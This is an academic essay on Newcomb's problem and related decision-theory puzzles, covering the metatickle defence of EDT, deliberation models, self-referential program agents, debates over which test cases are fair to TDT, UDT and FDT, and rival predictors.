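People usually know more about their beliefs and desires than about any category they belong to. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that this knowledge is enough to keep EDT from recommending bad choices. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. A woman who notices that she craves a cigarette already has evidence that she has the lesion. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about it, so EDT permits her to smoke.

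The craving is the "tickle" of the argument's name. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent would be a tickle in the chooser's little finger that occurs just when the million is in the box. She has no such tickle, but Eells thought that a rational chooser always has a substitute, which he called a *metatickle*, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

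1. Some common cause, such as the state of her brain beforehand, lies behind both her choice and the forecast. It can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are. Given that knowledge, the common cause makes no further difference to how likely she is to choose either option.
3. Statistical independence runs both ways. So, given that knowledge, her choice is no evidence about the common cause.
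4. Her choice was evidence about the box only because of the common cause, so now it is no evidence about the box either.

The gap is then zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the argument works, a rational and self-aware person never faces a choice on which EDT and CDT disagree in the way the problem requires. Some defenders of EDT welcomed this, because it let them agree with CDT about both the smoking lesion case and Newcomb's problem. But the argument does not show how EDT performs in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed remarks that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, and similarly a chooser with a fully informative metatickle violates Neal's crucial condition.

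The first step looks doubtful. Two people can share all their beliefs and desires and still choose differently because one follows EDT and the other follows CDT. The Predictor might have detected that difference. Eells replied that a rational person's decision rule doesn't vary with the common cause. Neal objects that this assumes all the players have found the correct rule, whereas the decades-long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people have been mistaken about decision theory, whichever side is right.

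Ahmed had another reason for denying that the lesion in the smoking case works through people's decision rules. A realistic lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard of its link with cancer, and for those who hadn't, EDT and CDT give the same advice. So the lesion must work through something else, such as desire. Neal answers with a story in which everybody knows the facts. Everyone would like to smoke, and interviews find no difference in belief or desire between smokers and non-smokers. Researchers have randomly assigned people to smoke and found no effect on cancer rates, but people who smoke by choice get cancer more often. The only remaining explanation seems to be a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. Nobody feels a craving that would indicate whether they have the lesion, so EDT advises against smoking, but Neal thinks they should smoke. He admits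 that the story is far-fetched, but it is hardly more so than the original, and it shows that the first step is not a necessary truth.

Eells might extend the metatickle to include the chooser's decision rule. A follower of CDT who knows that she follows it can work out that the Predictor has probably foreseen two-boxing. She expects an empty box and takes both, and her choice adds little to what she already believed. The extension is harder to apply to a follower of EDT. If she is sure that EDT will recommend one-boxing and that the Predictor foresaw this, then the box is probably full and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. But in that case EDT recommends taking both, so the Predictor should have foreseen that instead.

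David Lewis, who favoured CDT, attacked the second step. He granted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he argued that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Their choices may depend on something other than their beliefs and desires, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Most people are partly rational in this sense. So even if Eells was right about ideal agents, the case could still test the theories' recommendations for everyone else.

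### Whether deliberation closes the gap

Eells did not explain in detail how a chooser comes to know her beliefs and desires, which may change while she thinks. Richard Jeffrey similarly held that she should act on the beliefs she will have at the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms tested whether deliberation would take her to the point Eells and Jeffrey had in mind, using his model of a chooser who grows more confident that she will choose whichever option looks better, here by EDT's standard. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), Skyrms also assumed that the gap shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever option that is.

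The result disappointed Eells's supporters. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), where x is her probability of two-boxing, so that it peaks at 0.8 when she is completely undecided. At x = 0.5 one-boxing looks far better, so x falls until it reaches about 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001 and the two options look equally good. If x went any lower, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. She therefore stays almost sure that she will take one box. She ends up sure of two-boxing only if she was nearly sure of it to begin with. According to CDT, one-boxing is wrong, so the theories haven't been reconciled.

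Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which pushes the chooser out of her indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of her preferences as EDT understands them, so adding it makes a new theory. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption about the gap, so that it shrinks as the chooser learns more about her own attitudes, however sure she is about what she will do. She may start by leaning towards one box, as Skyrms's chooser does. But she keeps thinking when the options look equally good, because her choice is still correlated with the contents and she may have more to find out. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing begins to look better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

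This is a more believable picture of deliberation, since two options can look equally good long before a person understands her own motives. However, the model's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that she will come to understand them by thinking. In one version, the chooser ends up believing that the opaque box is empty whichever option she takes, and therefore that the Predictor would have been wrong about her if she took one box. If she has good evidence that the Predictor is right about nine one-boxers in ten, she needs a reason to believe she would be an exception, and introspection will not always provide one.

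Huttegger accepts that some of the evidence may stay out of the chooser's reach however long she thinks, because the Predictor could know more than she does about how she makes decisions. In that case, he says, she does not see herself as acting with *integrity*, by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her values and the decision rule she endorses. He considers integrity the most natural setting for decision theory. Perhaps it is, but Nozick's brain-measuring graduate student is the sort of Predictor who would know things about the chooser that she cannot find out by introspection. Huttegger's reconciliation therefore covers fewer versions of the story than one might expect.

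Khan finds a further limit by applying the same model to the Death in Damascus problem, an unstable case like the servant's flight to Samarra. Tereza meets Death in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and making the journey subtracts 1. Under EDT without any deliberation, she should stay, because Death will probably be waiting wherever she goes and staying avoids the journey. CDT gives no stable recommendation, although some versions settle on fleeing with a probability slightly under one half.

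Khan considers what happens if Tereza follows EDT but deliberates as Huttegger describes. She has two estimates of how likely Death is to be in Aleppo, one if she stays and one if she flees. On the simplest assumption about how she learns, these move towards each other at the same rate, so if they start at 1 and 99 per cent, they meet at 50. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she becomes certain that she will stay, and EDT and CDT still disagree. They would agree only if her deliberation took one particular route. In Newcomb's problem the route makes no difference, because two-boxing is better whatever the box contains. But in an unstable case, a description that leaves out how the agent's beliefs about herself develop may not settle what this kind of EDT recommends.

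### An agent that knows its own code

A computer program that can read its own source code may know even more about itself than Eells's chooser does. Vladimir_Nesov writes Newcomb's problem as a short program for such an agent. The program that represents the world runs the agent's code to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and runs it again to see what the agent takes. The forecast is therefore always right. Let A be the agent's choice, 1 for one box or 2 for both, and let U be the money it wins. The agent looks for proofs of statements about what it would win, and then takes the option with the larger proved amount. Two useful statements are provable, whatever the agent's code is like, as long as it eventually outputs 1 or 2:

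- If A = 1, then U = 1,000,000.
- If A = 2, then U = 1,000.

An agent that relies on these will take one box. The trouble is that in standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. "If the moon is made of cheese, then 2 + 2 = 5" counts as true, because the moon isn't made of cheese. So if the agent is in fact going to take both boxes, "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 1, then U = 50" are both true, which makes them useless as advice.

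Suppose the agent proves "if A = 1, then U = 0" before it proves the useful statement about one-boxing. It compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes. That choice makes "A = 1" false, which makes the misleading statement true. The agent has believed nothing false and made no invalid inference, but it has missed out on $999,000. EDT has a related difficulty with an option that the agent is certain not to take, but there the conditional probability is undefined and the agent gets no answer, whereas this agent can get any answer.

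In Nesov's safeguard, the agent applies a limited form of the diagonal trick to itself. It spends a fixed number of steps looking for proofs about its own choice and does the opposite of anything it proves. For example, if it proves that it will not take one box, it takes one box. A proof system that proves only truths can never produce such a proof within those steps, because the agent would make its conclusion false.

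This blocks the useless statement "if A = 1, then U = 0". Suppose the agent could prove it early on, along with "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". U can't have two values, so the two statements imply that A is not 1, and the proof of this is only slightly longer than their two proofs combined. If the safeguard lasts long enough to cover that proof, the agent will find it and respond by taking one box. That makes A = 1, so the system will have proved something false. Since the system proves only truths, the agent can't prove the useless statement that early. It acts on the useful statements and wins the million.

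The safeguard works only if the programmer knows roughly how long the useful proofs are. A commenter pointed out that the safeguard's time limit is part of the agent's code, so extending the limit might lengthen the proofs it has to cover. Nesov agreed that this can happen in general, but it doesn't in his example, where the useful proofs don't depend on the agent's code. When he also proposed the trick for Agent Simulates Predictor, Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov replied that he was not proposing a complete decision procedure.

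The difficulty is how an agent should reason about an option it will not take. This is not a fault in Newcomb's problem, since the program that represents the world is a few lines long and leaves nothing out. A theory for agents that know their own code has to solve the difficulty even if they never meet a Predictor.

### Choosers who toss a coin

A full description of the case must cover players who use a random device to keep their choices unpredictable, even to themselves. If every player tossed a fair coin and the Predictor could not foresee the results, it would be right only half the time, so a story that also gave it an accuracy of 0.9 would contradict itself. Nozick's rule that the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise discourages players from randomising. Neal finds the rule unmotivated, since people randomise sensibly in many games and nobody would accept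 a rule that took the million away from players who used logarithms while thinking.

Without the rule, randomising can reveal the forecast. In Neal's example, half the players have decided to one-box with a probability of 0.8, and the other half with a probability of 0.2. The Predictor can always tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee what their randomising devices will do. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. It is right about 80 per cent of the people who one-box and 80 per cent of those who two-box, so an outside observer would see an ordinary Newcomb problem with R at 0.8.

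A player who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8, however, can work out that the Predictor forecast one-boxing and that her box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if her device picks one box and wrong if it picks both. The gap is zero, so both theories advise her to ignore the device and take both boxes. But if she follows that advice, she was never really going to one-box with probability 0.8, and a Predictor who understood her well enough would not have put her in the first group.

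Neal considers relaxing his crucial condition for such players, so that the forecast only has to be right with probability R as assessed before the device gives its result. For the player in the example, that probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, as required. He uses the relaxed condition for some unusual cases in which a player does better by randomising. But it would not be enough to make a case a test between EDT and CDT, because the player in the example satisfies it and both theories give her the same advice.

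Neal thinks the question can usually be ignored in the ordinary problem, because each theory firmly prefers one option and its followers have no reason to randomise. A player who did want to randomise could do so without a coin. She could take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, which she is unlikely to know before she works it out. A Predictor who could follow her thoughts in enough detail might still foresee the result.

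The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a rule that allows for randomising without punishing it. If the Predictor forecasts that a player will one-box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. When the forecast is correct, the player wins $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, so according to EDT she should set p at 1. According to CDT, which treats the chance of a full box as already fixed, she should set p at 0. If players choose by tossing fair coins, the Predictor will be right about the final choice only half the time under this rule, but the two theories' recommendations still differ as much as in the original problem.

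## Cases that reward or punish a named theory

Suppose the Predictor always puts $1,000 in the visible box, and puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the player does not follow TDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone 2012), a LessWrong post, calls this case "Discrimination" and gives it as an example of a clearly unfair problem. TDT agents leave with $1,000 and everyone else leaves with $1,001,000, but nobody would reject TDT for this, since the difference doesn't depend on what the player chooses. Anyone can rig a case like this against any theory. Causal decision theorists think Newcomb's problem does something similar to them, and to assess that charge we need a way to tell rigged cases from fair ones.

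### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky imagines a Predictor who hates followers of some theory Q and always leaves the opaque box empty for them. Everyone, including Q-agents, then takes both boxes, because there is no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. He contrasts this with a Predictor who cares only about what the player will decide, and who treats her the same whether she maximises expected utility or picks the first option in alphabetical order. He calls the second kind of problem *decision-determined*. The mechanism that produces the payoffs may not refer to "any property of an agent except the decision-type", meaning the kind of choice she makes in a decision she actually faces at some point in the story.

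The test concerns the mechanism because a record of past results can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. In this record, the outcome seems to depend only on the choice. But there may be people with a different gene who would be ill for only a day after vaccine B, and who have never taken it. The mechanism then depends on genes as well as choices, so the problem fails the test.

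The mechanism may involve chance, so a problem in which the Predictor fills the box for 90 per cent of one-boxers qualifies. Nozick's original version does not, because its rule against tossing a coin penalises a way of deciding. Yudkowsky drops that rule. He also defines a narrower class of *action-determined* problems, in which the mechanism may refer only to acts the agent has already performed. He thinks CDT always gives the best advice on these. Newcomb's problem is not one of them, because the Predictor responds to a choice the player has not yet made.

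Yudkowsky and Soares later called a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs and what she gets "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". The restriction to the dilemma at hand excludes a Predictor who pays people for what they would do in some other problem. In the wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017), Yudkowsky lets payoffs depend on "choices and policies" but not directly on the agent's algorithm. Including policies allows the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor responds to a player's policy.

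These definitions were meant to support a claim about how well a decision theory can perform. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every situation, but they hope that one theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair situation. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses.

### Two cases that pass

drnickbone had already described two cases that seem to do this to TDT. In the first, the Predictor announces that before the player came in, it simulated an agent running TDT in this very problem. If the simulated agent took one box, the Predictor put $1 million in the opaque box, and if it took both, the Predictor left that box empty. The visible box holds $1,000 either way.

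A TDT agent reasons much as she does in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same procedure on the same problem, so they will choose alike, and she takes one box and wins $1,000,000. A follower of CDT or EDT can work through the same reasoning and conclude that the simulated agent took one box, so the million is there. Her own choice has no connection with the simulated agent's, so she takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000. A larger sum in the visible box widens the difference. If it holds $900,000, the TDT agent still leaves it, because $1,000,000 is more than $900,000, and everyone else wins $1.9 million.

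In the second case there are ten closed, numbered boxes, and the player may take only one. The Predictor has simulated TDT on this problem many times and put $1 million in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The least likely of ten boxes is taken at most 10 per cent of the time, so a TDT agent cannot win more often than that. Her best policy is to pick each box with equal probability, which produces a ten-way tie and puts the million in box 1. Anyone who follows another theory can work this out and take box 1. The TDT agent can work it out too, but if TDT agents acted on it, the Predictor would have put the money in a different box. With 1,000 boxes she would win one time in a thousand, and the others would still always win.

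In both cases, the player affects her payoff only through what she takes, whichever theory she follows. In the first, anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, including a TDT agent whose hand slipped. The mechanism refers to TDT only as a fixed program that the Predictor ran beforehand. The cases are therefore action-determined as well as decision-determined, so they pass the stricter test, which Newcomb's problem fails.

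### Near-copies and simulated players

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* proposed a program called TDT-prime, identical to TDT except for an irrelevant feature that prevents the Predictor from recognising it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would take both boxes and win, although it reasons the same way as TDT. On this view, the first case is a disguised version of Discrimination.

Another commenter made the idea more precise with two copies of TDT called Alice and Bob, whose source code differs only in a comment giving the program's name. If the Predictor reveals that it simulated Alice's code, Alice has to take one box because she cannot distinguish herself from the simulated program. Bob sees that the name is not his, infers that he is not the simulated program, and takes both boxes.

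This seems to let TDT escape the problem, but agents who distinguish themselves from one another so easily might stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter replied that each program in the Prisoner's Dilemma examines one just like itself apart from the name, so the same reasoning leads both to cooperate. In the Predictor's game, by contrast, the simulated Alice examines her own code, while Bob examines someone else's. That seems right, but the escape still fails if the Predictor reveals only that the simulated agent ran TDT, because Bob can then no longer tell that it was not him. Every variant of TDT also has its own bad case, in which the Predictor simulated that exact variant.

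A better diagnosis is that the players start with different information because of the theory they follow, not because of anything they decide. Followers of other theories can be sure that they are not the simulated agent, but a TDT agent cannot, since the simulated agent would see the same room and have the same thoughts. Some commenters concluded that this was a real unfairness and that Yudkowsky's definition did not cover it.

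(Some also suspected an infinite regress, because the simulated problem includes an announcement about a simulation. But the Predictor only has to make the same announcement to the simulated agent and wait for it to choose. The announcement is then false when the simulated agent hears it, which is awkward for a Predictor with a reputation for telling the truth, but not contradictory.)

The commenters also discussed a version that treats two theories alike. The Predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The average winnings of a theory's followers are:

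| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Your theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, so TDT's followers get $500,000 and CDT's get $501,000, although the Predictor favours neither theory. TDT could not do better by imitating CDT, because everyone would then get $1,000. One commenter said that CDT had simply made "a stupid mistake" that cost it less than it cost TDT, since a theory does $499,000 better by one-boxing whatever the other theory recommends. This argument assumes that we should judge a theory by what it recommends to all its followers, which a causal theorist would deny. But the table does show that a theory can do as well as possible and still finish behind a rival.

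### Skalse's construction

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to build such a case for any theory X, not just TDT. A transparent box holds $1,000. The player may take either that box or an opaque one, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise it holds $2,000. The player knows all this.

| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival theory recommends |
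|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box, for $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | The transparent box, for $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | The transparent box, for $1,000 |

In the last row, a follower of X may happen to do as well as the rival, but following X does not guarantee it. The rows cover every possibility if X always permits something. So no theory ensures that its followers do at least as well as everyone else in every problem of this sort. Adding an exception to X doesn't help, because "follow X, but take the opaque box in this problem" is a new theory with its own problem. If X's advice depends on the player's initial beliefs, the rule for filling the box can depend on them too.

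The construction resembles the diagonal argument, but it does not require anyone to predict the player's choice. Whoever fills the box only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if people can follow X. The construction works for EDT, whose followers treat taking the opaque box as evidence that EDT permits it and that the box is empty, so they settle for $1,000. The result for CDT is less clear. If a follower of CDT concludes that her theory permits only the transparent box, she knows that the opaque one holds $2,000, so by CDT she should take it. If she concludes that CDT permits the opaque box, she knows that it is empty. Her choice is unstable in the same way as that of the servant fleeing from Death, and the contents of the box are undetermined until somebody specifies what CDT recommends in unstable cases.

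Skalse considers three responses. The most obvious is to exclude the case as unfair, but it is hard to find a principle for doing so, because the player has a winning option and her payoff depends on what she takes, not on her theory. James Joyce defends CDT in Newcomb's problem by arguing that one-boxers get richer because they have better options, namely a full box. That defence does not apply here, because the boxes are the same for every player.

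One could also say that X gives the right advice even though a rival's followers end up richer, just as it can be right not to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win. But the person who declines the ticket doesn't know the winning number, whereas the player here has information that logically settles what is in the box. A defender of X might answer that X's followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box, so it is right to recommend the other one. But it would be strange to say that the rival's follower, who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, has chosen wrongly. What is rational would then depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to the remaining response, that the two players face different problems.

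To examine that idea, Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's situations can be equivalent:

- **Physical equivalence:** the same states are possible and the same acts are available, with the same consequences and the same value attached to each outcome.
- **Experiential equivalence:** the two people make identical observations before they choose.
- **Epistemic equivalence:** they give the same probability to every proposition.

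People who stand in front of the same boxes and see the same things usually have the same beliefs about their situation. Here, a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory have different beliefs because each knows which theory she follows. For the follower of X, taking the opaque box would be a sign that X permits it and that the box is empty, but it would not be for the follower of the rival. If people face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, these two face different problems, and the case does not show X doing worse than its rival on the same problem.

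The same standard may also rule out comparing players' winnings in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT who knows her theory can predict that she will take one box and infer that the million is probably there, while a follower of CDT can predict that she will take both and infer that it probably isn't. Their beliefs differ, so on this view they face different problems, and comparing their winnings gives us no evidence about their theories. The comparison would make sense only for players who cannot predict their own choices.

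A weaker standard might avoid this by requiring agreement only about how likely the opaque box is to be full given each act. Skalse notes that followers of X and its rival disagree about these probabilities, so the standard would exclude Skalse's case. It would keep Newcomb's problem. If we accept Neal's conditions and set R at 0.9, followers of EDT and CDT both put the chance of a full box at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and they differ only about which act they are likely to perform.

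### Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem

One could try to change the theory that loses in such cases instead of excluding them. Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) starts from what she calls the anti-Newcomb problem. The Predictor fills the boxes as usual, but bases its prediction on a simulation of what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. A UDT agent wins $1,000,000 and a CDT agent wins $1,001,000. This is drnickbone's first case with UDT in place of TDT, as Kosoy acknowledged when drnickbone pointed it out.

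Kosoy thinks the case reveals a flaw in how UDT agents locate themselves in the world, though she does not regard it as an argument for CDT. UDT agents locate themselves by their source code, using quining, a programming technique that lets a program refer to its own text. A UDT agent therefore regards the decision of anything that runs its code as its own. Kosoy finds this odd, since the people who build a robot know where it is and have no reason to let it think it might be some other machine with the same program.

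She proposes that an agent should also consider its origin, by asking what its *precursor*, the programmer or earlier program that created it, should have created. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the Predictor simulates whatever agent the precursor creates, so the precursor should create a one-boxer. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the Predictor simulates a UDT agent whatever the precursor does, so the precursor should create a two-boxer. An agent that follows this reasoning gets the best available result in both problems.

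In another case, the Predictor simulates the correct decision theory, whatever that is. Kosoy holds that the theory's followers should take both boxes. A precursor cannot change what the correct theory recommends, and if the theory recommends two-boxing, the opaque box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. A commenter objected that the followers would get $1,000,000 instead if the theory recommended one-boxing. Kosoy replied that by the "correct" theory she means the one that a rational precursor should build into its creations, and that if this theory recommended one-boxing here, a precursor could gain $1,000 by building in a different one. Her answer is consistent, but it means that the theory's followers give up $999,000 so that nobody else can beat them by $1,000.

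Turning the idea into a formula also proved difficult. In Kosoy's simplest version, the agent supposes that its precursor produced an agent with a certain policy, and calculates how well things would go. But an agent with enough computing power may suspect that its precursor produced an agent that reasons by this formula. If the Predictor is simulating the formula too, the agent's choice becomes correlated with the simulation again, and the agent may take one box. Kosoy therefore has the agent imagine that the precursor produced a lookup table, which lists a response to every possible input. Such tables would be astronomically large, so in a further version the agent spends a fixed time searching for a good program and then runs the best one found. In a version that needs less computation, the agent considers only the input it has actually received, but this fails whenever its responses to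 other inputs matter.

One commenter worried that agents who identify themselves by origin would not cooperate with their own copies. Kosoy answered that they would if their precursors were in symmetrical positions. Wei Dai raised the harder problem that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn what it really produced. The agent would then have to evaluate alternatives it knew to be false. Kosoy suggested doing the evaluation with no more computing power than the precursor had, but said she needed to think about it further. Like Nesov's agent, which can read its own code, Kosoy's has trouble reasoning about options it will not take.

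She also discussed a Predictor who penalises anyone who makes the same choice as a follower of the correct theory. If those followers choose at random, with numbers the Predictor cannot foresee, every option is equally likely and all players run the same risk. This works against a Predictor who responds only to how likely each option is, but not in the ten-box case, where the tie-breaking rule guarantees that everyone else wins if the followers are equally likely to choose each option.

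A mathematical result in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* helps explain why UDT loses in these cases. The result covers formal problems in which agents who make the same choice provably get the same outcome. On such a problem, a version of UDT that searches for proofs does at least as well as any given rival if its proof system can establish the rival's choice and outcome. This version can therefore do worse than a rival only when it cannot prove one or the other. A stronger proof system would solve the problem at hand, but the strengthened version is a different program, and somebody could build a new case around it.

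### Whether Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to develop CDT, accepted in 1978 that one-boxers usually end up as millionaires. They concluded that if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and pays well for it, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Joyce later told the story of Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type. But she insists that she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice, because $1,000 was the most she could get given her own type.

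Comparing Newcomb's problem with Discrimination weakens the charge. If the Predictor hated followers of CDT, they would find the opaque box empty even if they took only that box. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes only the opaque box probably finds a million in it, however she reached her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is much more plausible that agents cannot choose their decision procedure than that they cannot choose their actions. Yudkowsky adds that Rachel only wishes she were someone who takes one box, however she came to be that person, and does not envy Irene's genes or way of thinking.

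This defence depends on how the Predictor works. A Predictor who found out each player's theory and looked up its recommendation could have an excellent record, since people mostly do what their theories recommend. But a follower of CDT who took just one box on this occasion would find it empty. That Predictor does sort people by theory, and Yudkowsky's test excludes it. The usual story doesn't specify which kind of Predictor the player faces, or therefore whether she has grounds for complaint.

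Yudkowsky also considers the more general complaint that the purpose of making decisions is to bring about good consequences through our acts. On this view, a Predictor who pays people for any other feature of their decisions might as well pay them for believing that the sky is green. He thinks the best answer is Derek Parfit's example of a man whose car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver around can tell whether the man is lying when he promises a reward for being rescued, and will leave him there if he is. The man knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what is worse for him, so he cannot make the promise convincingly. This situation arises because people respond to what they expect others to do, not because someone designed it to punish a theory. The example makes Newcomb's problem seem less arbitrary, although a causal theorist can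 still say that paying once home would be irrational.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published part of a referee report in which he objects to the whole appeal to fairness. He asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is about what would have happened had she acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a third reading on which agents who follow FDT do better in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

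He points out that the result also depends on when we start counting. Among people who can already see a million dollars in a transparent box, followers of CDT get $1,000 more than followers of FDT. If we also count how often each group gets to see the million, followers of FDT do better.

Schwarz adds a case in which he thinks FDT does worse by any reasonable measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT with the same father also exists, but can avoid the misery. The case is structured much like the anti-Newcomb problem, because the outcome depends on what a fixed theory recommended to somebody else. A defender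 of FDT could call it unfair for the same reason, although it involves no hostile Predictor.

Yudkowsky's own argument supports part of Schwarz's complaint. He describes an agent, Gloria, who works out which decision-type has the highest expected payoff and then makes that type of decision. He argues that nobody can systematically beat her on decision-determined problems, just as nobody can beat a follower of CDT on action-determined ones. If so, each class of problems has its own best theory, and choosing which class is fair nearly amounts to choosing the theory. Gloria's record also depends on her knowing in advance what each decision-type would get. In a version of drnickbone's case in which the Predictor simulates Gloria, she would have to know her own decision before she could know those payoffs.

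### What a definition of fairness has to do

Comparing theories by their winnings requires a definition of an admissible test case that includes Newcomb's problem but excludes cases built around a particular theory. The table shows how well four conditions separate these cases, assuming that players know which theory they follow. Skalse's case and the anti-Newcomb problem get the same results as drnickbone's first case.

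| Condition | Newcomb's problem | Discrimination | drnickbone's first case | Ten boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend only on decision-types | Admits | Excludes | Admits | Admits |
| Payoffs depend only on acts already performed | Excludes | Excludes | Admits | Admits |
| Players agree on every probability | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| Players agree on the contents given each act | Admits | Excludes | Excludes | Admits |

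The last condition comes closest. It fails in the ten-box case because a TDT agent who has settled on choosing at random knows, like every other player, that the million is in box 1. The players differ only in what their theories let them do about it. The condition also favours EDT's perspective. A causal theorist cares about what the contents causally depend on, and in that respect Skalse's case treats everyone alike, whereas Newcomb's problem gives one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

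Forbidding any mention of a theory would not work either, because the Predictor could simulate someone picked at random from a population in which nearly everyone happens to run TDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest changing the comparison instead of the definition. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, and Carl, who follows CDT, might win it. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. In drnickbone's first case, the Predictor would then simulate CDT when the player follows CDT. That player would find the opaque box empty and get $1,000, while a TDT player gets $1,000,000 when the Predictor simulates TDT. In the ten-box case, a theory that always picks the same box never wins in its own version, so TDT's 10 per cent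 is the best that any theory can manage. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. A causal theorist would also object that simulating the player's own theory restores the link between her choice and the contents of the box, and the two sides already disagree about whether that link should count.

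None of these definitions is both neutral and correct in how it sorts the cases. But a player can still choose well or badly in an unfair problem. If a Predictor gave every follower of CDT a billion dollars just for turning up, and otherwise ran Newcomb's problem as usual, TDT agents could never win as much, but by TDT's standards they should still take the million and not the thousand.

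## Rival predictors and the need for a prior

The usual story has one predictor, who rewards one-boxers. We can just as easily imagine a predictor who rewards people for taking both boxes, and someone deciding what kind of chooser to be might meet either. This rival predictor is a problem for the chooser herself, whereas predictors who punish people for following a particular decision theory are mainly a problem for those comparing theories.

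Yudkowsky came close to the issue in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), while discussing an AI that can rewrite its own code. If the AI expects to face Newcomb's problem, it should turn itself into a one-boxer beforehand. If it expects a problem of this general kind but doesn't know which, it needs a disposition that tends to earn high rewards on all of them. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could specify that disposition formally. A reader later gave two-boxers the simpler advice to become disposed to take one box today, since they have no reason to wait until Omega appears.

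### Upsilon

The LessWrong user cousin_it replied by inventing a second predictor, Upsilon. (cousin_it had posted a similar argument about another problem on 1 June 2010, and extended it to Newcomb's problem some time afterwards.) Upsilon also offers two boxes, but puts $2 million in the opaque one only for people who would take one box from Upsilon and both boxes from Omega. Upsilon forecasts what they would do with Omega even if they never meet Omega. Suppose that the visible box holds $1,000 in both games and that neither predictor makes mistakes. There are then four possible dispositions:

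| Boxes taken from Omega | Boxes taken from Upsilon | Omega pays | Upsilon pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One | Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | One | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nobody can win the large prize from both. The case is no help to CDT, whose followers take both boxes every time and get $1,000 from either predictor. The real competition is between the two dispositions that treat the predictors differently. Let p be the chance of meeting Omega and q the chance of meeting Upsilon. The expected winnings are:

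One box from Omega, both from Upsilon: p × $1,000,000 + q × $1,000

Both boxes from Omega, one from Upsilon: p × $1,000 + q × $2,000,000

Being a one-boxer with Omega pays better only if 999,000p is more than 1,999,000q, so p must be at least slightly more than twice q. This assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the chooser, that she can tell the predictors apart and believes what they tell her, and that no third predictor's payout depends on how she would treat Omega. The assumption that the predictors never err matters less. If every forecast has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and Upsilon's two forecasts err independently, p must still be more than about 1.8 times q.

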